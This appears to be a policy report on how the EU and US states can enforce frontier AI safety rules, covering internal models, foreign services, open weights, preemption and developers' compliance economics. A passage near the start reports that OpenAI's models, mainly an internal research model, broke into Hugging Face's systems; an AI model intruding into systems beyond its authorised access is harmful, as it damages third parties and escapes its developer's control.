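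It is less clear which agreement applies. GATT covers goods, but a chatbot served from another country looks more like a service, which would fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATS has a similar exception for life and health, but a country's duties under it depend partly on which sectors the country has agreed to open. In 2005 the Appellate Body applied GATS to an American ban on online gambling from Antigua, so the agreement can cover remote services. No comparable ruling settles whether two chatbots count as alike when only one was trained safely.

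Political retaliation may be a bigger obstacle than a WTO case. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. Europe has few advanced chips of its own, so chip restrictions could badly hurt its AI companies even if the rule that provoked them were lawful.

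### Models that never go on sale

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reported that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model it had used only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, asked whether the AI Act applies to models used only internally and warned companies not to assume that it doesn't.

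Recital 97, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, exempts a developer's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant duties. A frontier model would normally belong to that group, so the recital suggests that a developer would not avoid these duties by keeping the model inside the company.

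The articles themselves are less helpful. Apollo Research notes that article 2 applies the Act to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, so its absence suggests that internal use of a model does not count. Even on a broader reading, the use would have to take place in the EU, so use by engineers in Dublin might bring a model within the Act when the same use in San Francisco would not. The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer could try to claim that exemption for an internal research model.

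The Commission's guidelines may offer a firmer basis, because the Commission treats everything a developer does with a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company sells one version in Europe and keeps another version from the same run for its researchers, the duties arguably cover both. This argument would not extend to a model from a separate run that no European customer uses.

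A developer could also profit in Europe from a model it never sells there. It could train a large "parent" model, keep it internal, and sell a smaller model trained on its outputs, a method called distillation. The only part of the parent's compute that counts towards the threshold is what it uses to generate those outputs. Suppose the parent has 2 trillion weights and generates 1 trillion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so generating them takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including the parent's 1 trillion, takes another 3 × 10²⁴. The total of 7 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold, even if training the parent took 5 × 10²⁶.

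The Commission could designate the small model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. It might also treat the two models as one, since it deliberately defines "model" broadly and gives distillation as a reason. Either step requires it to know that the parent model exists.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call behaviour like this "avoision", meaning that it obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They expect some companies to respond to the AI Act by distancing their models from the European market on paper. One precedent they cite is the EU's regulation of genetically modified crops, where seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar traits but did not count as genetically modified. Producers can avoid a rule that defines a product by how it was made if another method gives a similar result.

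A carmaker earns nothing from a car it keeps in the factory, but a developer can use an unreleased model to write software, run its business and build the next model. As models take over more of a developer's research, the value of keeping one internal may rise, and the threat of losing customers will then matter less. A mandate based only on sales would miss some of the most dangerous uses, including the kind that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

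### Services offered from abroad

A regulator may also struggle to act against a seller that has no office, staff or money in the country. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

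The order relied on data protection law, which, like the AI Act, covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe. The order made DeepSeek harder to get, though people who had already installed the app could reportedly keep using it. DeepSeek later became more cooperative. Italy's competition authority investigated whether the chatbot warned users clearly enough about false answers, and closed the case around the start of 2026 after the company promised better warnings.

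Collecting money from a company with no presence in Europe is harder. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photos gathered online. The French data protection authority fined it 20 million euros in 2022 and another 5.2 million the next year for failing to comply, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million in 2024. Clearview argued that European law did not apply to it, and the Dutch authority began considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

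Large frontier developers are easier to reach than Clearview, because they have offices and business customers in Europe and want subscribers there. A smaller developer with a free website has less to lose. The Italian case suggests that app stores, payment firms and internet providers may be better targets than such a developer. The Commission addresses its orders under the AI Act's chapter on models to the developer, so measures against these intermediaries would have to rest on other laws.

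A foreign developer may also deny that it offers anything in Europe and state in its terms of use that Europeans may not use the service. Slaughter and May (2026) note that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI systems discuss the limits of relying on terms of use alone. Blocking European internet addresses and payment cards would be better evidence that a developer has left the market. Some users will get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, but few of them are likely to be ordinary customers.

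### Open-weight models

The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some of its paperwork if their licence lets anyone use, change and share them. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights in Europe has the same duties as one that keeps them private. But an order to withdraw an open-weight model does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

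A company that earns its money from European subscriptions will lose revenue if it breaks the rules, while one that gives its weights away may have no European revenue to protect. However, many open-weight developers also sell access to their models and would like European customers.

In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. If a safety mandate held back a closed model for three months, anyone in the country might be able to download an unchecked foreign model of similar ability by the time the regulator approved the closed one. The mandate would still have prevented the closed model from causing harm in the meantime, but it would have given the country little time before the same abilities became available.

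The three-month figure could be too high or too low. Such estimates rely on standard tests, which may not measure the abilities that worry regulators most. For instance, an open-weight model can score close to a closed one and still be much worse at planning a biological attack. The estimate also reflects a market in which closed models are on sale, so open-weight developers can study them and train on their outputs. A mandate that delayed closed models might therefore slow open ones as well.

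The law can easily reach European companies that host or build on foreign open-weight models. Arnold & Porter explained that if the original developer has excluded the EU, a company that brings the model to market there becomes responsible for it. That company would have to document a training run it did not carry out, using records it may never have seen. Many would probably choose another model, which would keep the foreign one out of mainstream products in Europe but would not affect a criminal running the weights on rented chips.

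## Can one US state set the rule for frontier AI?

A US state's rules can bind a frontier developer even after the developer moves its training or headquarters elsewhere, as long as it still serves the state's residents. The three states with such laws have mostly required things the largest developers were already doing. A state could probably go further and make safe training a condition of sale. But Congress can override state rules, and a bill in the House would override much of what the three states have passed.

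### California's position in cars and in AI

California accounts for about 11 percent of the American car market, and most of the carmakers it regulated were based elsewhere. California has a large market for AI and also hosts much of the industry. In his 2024 veto message for SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, which makes it easier for Californian officials to obtain their records and question their staff.

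Much frontier AI training happens outside California. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and OpenAI's Abilene site is in Texas, so a rule that covered only training runs in California would miss both. California also has less control over sales of AI than over sales of cars. It can refuse to register a new car that lacks the right certificate, but it doesn't register chatbots, so it has to take a developer to court to enforce a rule.

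Other states have followed California on AI, as they did on cars. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty 2026), though it is unclear how anyone would measure a state's share of that market. The states using California's car standards also account for about 40 percent of new car registrations.

Unlike with car standards, New York was free to write its own AI law, and its legislature initially did so with the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law.

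### Whom do the three laws cover?

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights, decide whether to release a model, and manage the risks of using it internally, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

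When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

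New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. The table shows the main differences, based on AGORA's text, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
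| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

These penalties are small for the companies. A developer with $50 billion in revenue earns $1 million in about ten minutes, whereas the EU's maximum fine would cost it 11 days of sales. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit can damage a company's reputation. But none of the three laws gives the state anything like the EPA's power to keep an uncertified car off the market.

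### Would the laws follow a developer to Texas?

Suppose a Californian developer moves its training and then headquarters to Texas, but keeps serving customers in all three states. SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't mention an office, a data centre or a customer in California. Taken literally, it would cover a Texan company with no Californian users. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because California's courts presume that the state's laws apply only within its borders unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise.

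If a developer serves Californians, the state would have a good basis for requiring the report due at a model's release. It would have a weaker basis for demanding risk summaries about a model the developer uses only in its Austin offices. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but those protections might not cover staff who work entirely in Texas.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Any one of these is enough, so a developer that moved to Texas would remain covered while it served New Yorkers. A separate model that it trained and used only in Texas would probably fall outside the law. MeriTalk describes the Illinois law as covering frontier developers above the revenue threshold. If that law has no further test, a move to Texas would raise much the same issues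 in Illinois as in California.

Moving a company's headquarters out of a state would make some lawsuits against it harder to bring there. A state's courts can hear almost any claim against a company based there, but a claim against an outside company generally has to relate to its activities in the state. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If OpenAI had been based in Texas and had done the testing there, California would probably have had to show a closer connection to the state, such as harm to its residents.

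### SB 1047's duties before training

SB 53 applies once a developer begins training but requires nothing before then. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. Before training a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. The protocol would have had to describe tests for whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

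The developer would then have had to run such tests before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could have done neither. The bill was milder than a licensing requirement because developers did not need the state's permission to start training, but it did set a limit on acceptable risk, which SB 53 does not.

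The penalties were also much higher. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the hypothetical $1.2 billion run, the maximum for a first violation would have been $120 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

SB 1047 defined a developer by what it trained, without requiring a link to California. Even if the bill covered only companies doing business in the state, as Senator Wiener described it, a company might train a model in Texas and only later decide to offer it in California. By then it would be too late to take the steps the bill required before training, so the bill would have imposed duties on work in Texas before the model had any connection to California.

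The state could avoid much of this difficulty by banning the sale of a frontier model in California unless its developer took those steps before training it. The rule would then apply only to developers that sold the model in California, and they would have to plan for it before training.

### Can a state set conditions on training elsewhere?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer in Texas could use it to challenge a California rule on how it trains its models.

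The closest precedent is a California ballot measure, approved in 2018, that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. California buys about 13 percent of the country's pork, nearly all of it from other states. Pork producers argued that farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns. Meat from one pig can also end up in many states, so they said California was in effect regulating the whole industry.

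In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against pork producers who had challenged a California law restricting pork sales based on how the pigs were raised. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it affects how people do business elsewhere. The law treated farmers in California and Iowa the same way, so it did not discriminate. A state can therefore make the way a product was made a condition of selling it, even if most of the work happens in other states.

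The producers came closer to winning on a second argument, that the law's burden on interstate commerce was clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of them, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh that burden against a moral interest in animal welfare. The Court voted 5–4 to dismiss the case, but six justices wanted to keep the balancing test for laws of this kind.

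A Californian condition on training would be easier to defend than the pork rule in some respects. It would also apply to Californian developers, many of them larger than their out-of-state competitors, so it would hardly look protectionist. The state could also argue that it was protecting its residents from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and judges are more used to weighing safety than the welfare of animals in other states.

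On the other hand, the burden could be much larger. A farmer can keep some pigs in bigger pens for California, but a developer can't sensibly train a second frontier model for one state. The developer would have to follow California's rule nationwide or leave the Californian market. A rule requiring a few weeks of testing might well pass the balancing test. If the rule cost each developer $1.5 billion in delays, as in the earlier invented example, the outcome would be much harder to predict.

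A direct rule on training that isn't tied to a sale would be riskier. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on company takeovers that could block share purchases between people outside the state. The majority in *Ross* distinguished California's law from that one because the Illinois law directly regulated transactions with no connection to Illinois. Even having a company's headquarters in the state may not be enough of a connection. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down the part of a California law that required sellers living in the state to pay artists a royalty on art sold elsewhere. The decision predates *Ross*, but it suggests that California can't safely regulate everything its AI companies do in Texas.

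### Can Washington override the states?

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and Congress can use it to stop states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify laws it considered too burdensome and make some federal broadband money conditional on states not having them. The order also asked two other agencies to look for ways to use their existing powers to preempt state laws.

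The privacy group EPIC has opposed every step towards preemption since then. In late November 2026 it was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A federal agency can preempt one only if Congress has given it the power, and no existing statute clearly gives an agency that power over frontier AI.

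The Justice Department's first major case concerned a different kind of AI law. In April 2026 it intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The department argued that the law required unconstitutional discrimination, because companies had to prevent unequal outcomes between groups but could favour some groups to increase diversity. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027.

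The lawsuit may have added to the pressure on Colorado's legislators, but they had been trying to revise the law since 2024. The case also has little bearing on SB 53, which does not concern discrimination. The Justice Department would need another argument against a frontier law, most likely one based on the dormant Commerce Clause, and *Ross* has made that argument harder to win.

Congress could block state rules on AI development. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the draft to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most, but noted that many laws cover both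 development and deployment. A ban on selling unsafely trained models would be hard to classify because it would restrict sales based on how a model was developed.

The two sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would prohibit states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits and incident reporting, but would let them regulate the companies and people who deploy or use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three state laws as examples of what the clause targets. In return, developers would have similar federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties.

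The prohibition, as summarised, does not mention a state ban on releasing unsafe models, so a state might argue that it could still pass one. Developers would probably reply that such a ban conflicted with the bill's emergency powers, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of another updated version, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the July bill but thought passing this kind of legislation would be "a pretty heavy lift", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were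 ready.

If such a bill passed, California would be in a weaker position than it was with cars. Its car rules rest on a waiver written into federal law. That waiver also largely protected them from challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, because Congress can authorise states to do things the clause would otherwise forbid. California needs no waiver for AI today, since Congress has not barred states from regulating it. But the summary of the July bill includes no similar exception for California, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

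### Do developers apply the state rules nationwide?

Developers follow at least the public parts of SB 53 nationwide, mainly because it would be difficult to comply only in California. The framework the law requires has to cover a developer's frontier models whether or not Californians use them. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53, which anyone in the country can read. Protecting a model's weights from theft in California also protects people in other states from misuse of those weights.

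Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers offer the same models throughout the country. This is a reasonable inference about how companies will behave, but the firm doesn't compare companies' practices across states. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by early December 2026, so the only practical experience comes from California's first year.

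SB 53's effect is harder to determine. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though their reporting was inconsistent. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law. Developers would probably have published some kind of framework everywhere without SB 53. The law's main effect may be that they now risk a penalty if they abandon or ignore their frameworks.

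Some duties have little direct effect outside California. Developers report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised summaries, so a regulator in Ohio may learn of an incident but not which company was involved.

The Illinois audits should be a better test of one state's influence, because they go beyond what California and New York require. Wilson Sonsini writes that from 2028 a large developer must give an independent auditor the unredacted versions of its published documents and any other material needed for the audit. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer could hardly limit such an audit to its Illinois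 business, since it uses the same framework and weights for customers everywhere.

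## Do developers comply with a large market or withdraw from it?

The largest AI developers have mostly complied with European rules. When they have held a model back from Europe, they have often released it there later or without a feature, and they have kept selling their other products. The option to hold a model back weakens a mandate that applies at release, because a developer can wait in one market and continue as before in the others. If a mandate requires proof of safety before training, a developer that trained without it can't make up for that by delaying the release.

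### Bradford's five conditions

The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, is de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rules worldwide and de jure when other governments copy them. Anu Bradford, who coined the term in 2012, lists five conditions for it. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, the rules must be strict, they must target something that cannot move away, and companies must find it too expensive to vary the product by market.

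Europe has about 450 million consumers, and the leading American developers all sell to them. A company will stay in a market if leaving would cost it more than complying. American developers tend to earn more at home than in Europe, so the European market is large enough to keep them there if the rules are cheap to follow, but may not be if they are expensive.

The EU's capacity to enforce its rules on frontier models is largely untested, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. In June 2026 it appointed a panel of scientists to advise it, but its staff have to judge safety evidence from companies that can pay specialists much more than the Commission can.

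No other large market has regulated catastrophic risks from these models as strictly. But developers still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a rule can spread only if it requires more than companies already do.

For the fourth condition, Bradford contrasts consumers, who stay where they live, with capital, which can leave. A rule about models sold to Europeans meets the condition, while a rule about training runs in Europe does not. Business customers fall in between, because a multinational bank that can't use a model in Paris may be able to give the work to its New York office.

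The answer on the last condition differs between training and release. Repeating a training run for a second market could cost more than a billion dollars. Once the weights exist, a developer can cheaply vary the filters, features and paperwork by country, since it knows roughly where each user is, and can vary the release date even more cheaply. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) use the term "early forking" for cases where two versions of a product have to diverge early in development. They expect companies to avoid this by selling the compliant version more widely. By that reasoning, rules on training should spread to other markets more readily than rules on release, provided the developer complies at all.

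### Two forecasts from 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote before ChatGPT's release, when the proposed AI Act contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. The proposal concentrated on "high-risk" systems, such as software in medical devices or for managing workers, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast that large American companies would apply some of the proposal's requirements worldwide, and that other governments would copy parts of the law. They thought developers of general-purpose models might build in EU requirements so that their customers' products would comply by default. They also foresaw that legislators might add duties for such models, which legislators later did.

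Alex Engler expected EU rules to have less effect outside Europe in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022. Engler distinguished AI on a shared international platform from AI that a company builds for local customers. LinkedIn's job recommendation algorithms learn from users worldwide, so a European requirement would tend to change them for everyone. A company that builds a different hiring tool for each country would probably follow the EU's rules only in its European tools. Engler also predicted that most websites would tell all visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice is trivial.

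Neither forecast has had a proper test yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Engler's distinction is also useful for frontier models, although the paper did not apply it to them. Users everywhere share one set of weights, just as LinkedIn users share one platform, but the developer can switch off access country by country.

Siegmann and Anderljung's judgement that the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter rules than the EU has held up less well. Congress has passed nothing stricter, but in June 2026 the Trump administration held back frontier models without any new law, which the EU has never done.

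There is some sign of a de jure effect. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP to assess and reduce risks, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Both requirements resemble the EU's, though South Korea may also have borrowed from American proposals, which used the same threshold first. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, so the Korean law would add little to the pressure on a developer.

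### How often do developers keep models from Europe?

Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules when products reach Europe late or not at all. They have an interest in saying so because it may win them looser rules. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examines this claim for language models. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compares their availability in the EU and UK with that in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

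Developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. Those percentages equal about 41 and 26 releases, so the study's total of 68 cases seems to count the two markets separately. Regulation was probably the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, a lack of support for a language or a product that wasn't ready.

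The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European software developers could still build the model into their own products from the day it was released.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video were affected more than text-only models. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement in the EU and to EU regulators being slow to explain how the law applies to language models. If that is correct, a safety mandate with a clear standard and a quick decision could cause fewer delays than a milder but unclear one.

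### What the delays changed

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned four weeks later with an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Around the same time, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. That setting looks like a small Brussels effect, though OpenAI may also have been responding to business customers who wanted more privacy.

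Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had complained in June that Google had not given it enough information. Google then explained its use of data more clearly and gave users more control. It did not have to train its model again.

Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. In June 2024 it postponed a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, at the Irish regulator's request. A month later it said it would not offer the EU its next models that could interpret images. Its licence for those open-weight models excluded people and companies based in the EU, although they could still use products that others had built on the models. Meta began training on the European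 posts in May 2025, after a German court declined to stop it.

European law affected Meta's training, even though Meta could run the computation anywhere, because the law protected data about people in Europe. It affected only the use of that data. Meta kept training on posts by Americans and released the resulting models outside Europe.

Meta's high rate probably reflects how it makes money. It gives its open-weight models away, so withholding one from Europe costs it little revenue. But a serious breach of EU data protection law can cost a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, and in 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros over transfers of Facebook data to the United States.

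### The limits of the GovAI study

Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, though they restricted a few models, such as OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. Anthropic later withdrew its most capable models because of an American export-control order. GovAI suggests that the US government's security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to models more than European law does.

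The improvement has several possible causes: AI companies have hired lawyers, they have more reason to sell widely, and regulators have clarified the rules. The improvement is weak evidence of how companies will react to the AI Act. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years studied and were not yet enforceable.

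The study's causal claims are tentative, since companies rarely publish their reasons and may prefer to blame a regulator for a product that wasn't ready. The study also leaves out xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers. It counts releases, so a minor variant can weigh as much as a flagship model.

Using the American release date as the baseline creates a more basic problem. If a developer held a model back for three months everywhere to satisfy EU regulators, the EU and the United States would receive it on the same day and the study would record no delay. The study would also miss an ability that the developer removed from the model worldwide. It therefore measures how often developers treat Europe differently and can't measure the Brussels effect, in which developers apply changes made for the EU everywhere.

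### Who signed the EU code of practice?

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

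Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had still not signed in June 2026, but it has not left the European market. It has to comply with the Act by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission than a signatory would, so refusing the code was a much smaller step than withdrawal.

No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories, which matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) describes a possible future in which open-weight developers release models more responsibly to protect their reputation and market access, and Europe shapes the norms through trade. That could happen, but there is little evidence for it so far.

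It is hard to find a change outside Europe that the code caused. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. The code's drafters started from practices like these, which explains much of the resemblance between the code and what companies do. The code does add duties, such as sending regulators a detailed justification before a release, but the public does not see most of those documents.

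The summaries of training content that the Act requires are easier to check. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, reports that researchers had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing when enforcement began in August 2026. The published summaries were hard to find. The researchers came across some by accident, and OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. The law now lets people outside Europe learn something about the data behind these models, but it is unknown whether any developer chose different data as a result.

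California's law took effect five months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models and binds many of the same companies. When one of them publishes a better framework in 2026, it is hard to tell which law caused the improvement.

### A worked example

None of these rules made a developer wait months for permission, so the record can't show what it would do if one did. A calculation at least shows what the answer depends on. Take a developer that earns a profit of $40 billion a year. All the figures are invented:

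- The developer releases one new model a year and makes 20 percent of its profit in a market that introduces a safety mandate.
- If it never offers the new model there, its customers in that market switch to competitors and it loses $8 billion.
- Complying costs $1 billion for testing and paperwork, plus the cost of any delay.
- A three-month delay costs 10 percent of the year's profit in each market where the model is late, and a six-month delay costs 20 percent.

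Suppose first that the developer has to delay the release everywhere. A three-month delay then costs $4 billion, which brings the total cost of compliance to $5 billion. That is less than the $8 billion at stake, so the developer complies. With a six-month delay, compliance costs $9 billion, so the developer withdraws.

But the developer can release the model on time elsewhere and wait only in the regulated market. The delay then costs $0.8 billion (10 percent of $8 billion), which brings the total cost of compliance to $1.8 billion. The developer has little reason to leave, and the mandate doesn't affect how it trains abroad or when it releases there. The table repeats the calculation for a market that provides 80 percent of the profit.

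| Cost to the developer | Market with 20% of profit | Market with 80% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | $8 billion | $32 billion |
| Comply, three-month wait everywhere | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Comply, six-month wait everywhere | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Comply, three-month wait in this market only | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Comply, six-month wait in this market only | $2.6 billion | $7.4 billion |

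With 80 percent of its profit at stake, the developer complies in every row. Waiting only in the regulated market now saves it just $0.8 billion over a three-month wait everywhere. The developer might give up that saving to launch worldwide on the same day, especially if customers elsewhere prefer a model the regulator has already examined. A very large market can therefore determine when the model is released elsewhere, while a smaller one mostly delays it for its own residents.

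For a wait that applies everywhere, the longest delay the developer would accept follows from setting the cost of compliance equal to the cost of withdrawal:

break-even delay in months = 30 × share of profit − 0.75

With a share of 20 percent, the developer leaves if the delay exceeds about five months, and with 80 percent it would accept a delay of up to 23 months. The assumptions are less realistic for the second figure, since customers would be unlikely to wait two years for a model.

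The result also depends on how many customers would stay with an older model. If half the profit in the smaller market came from customers willing to keep using last year's model, withholding the new one there would cost only $4 billion, and even a three-month wait everywhere would no longer be worth it. Developers have already done something similar in Europe, where they kept selling older products while withholding a new one.

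Waiting in one market has some value for other markets. The $1 billion of tests covers the same weights that people use elsewhere, so if the testers find a serious flaw, the developer may fix it for everyone. But by then, users abroad will have had the model for months, and anyone who wanted to misuse it could have done so from there.

### If the proof is due before training

Now suppose the mandate allows sales only of models whose developers showed, before training began, that it would be safe. A developer that wants to sell in the regulated market has to wait for approval before training, which delays the model in every market. The delay costs $5 billion if approval takes three months and $9 billion if it takes six. The developer can no longer limit the delay to the regulated market, which would have cost $1.8 billion. If it starts training without approval, it can never sell that model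 in the regulated market.

For the market with 20 percent of the profit, the developer's choice then depends on how quickly the regulator acts. The developer changes how it trains for the whole world if the procedure takes three months, but leaves the market if it takes six. Developers could shorten the delay by applying while their previous model is still in training, but the earlier they apply, the less they know about the model they are going to build.

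There is one more way out, which is to train twice. The developer starts a first run at once for the rest of the world, waits for approval, and then trains a second model for the regulated market. Take $1.2 billion for the second run, the price of the run in the earlier example about moving abroad. With a three-month approval the total is:

$1 billion + $1.2 billion + $0.8 billion = $3 billion

Training twice would make no sense for a small market, but it might for one that supplies a fifth of a large developer's profit. There, it is cheaper than waiting everywhere if the developer has spare chips. If the second run instead delayed the company's next model by three months in every market, the delay would cost another $4 billion, and the developer would do better to wait for approval and train once. In the market with 80 percent of the profit, training twice costs $5.4 billion even with spare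 chips, slightly more than the $5 billion for waiting.

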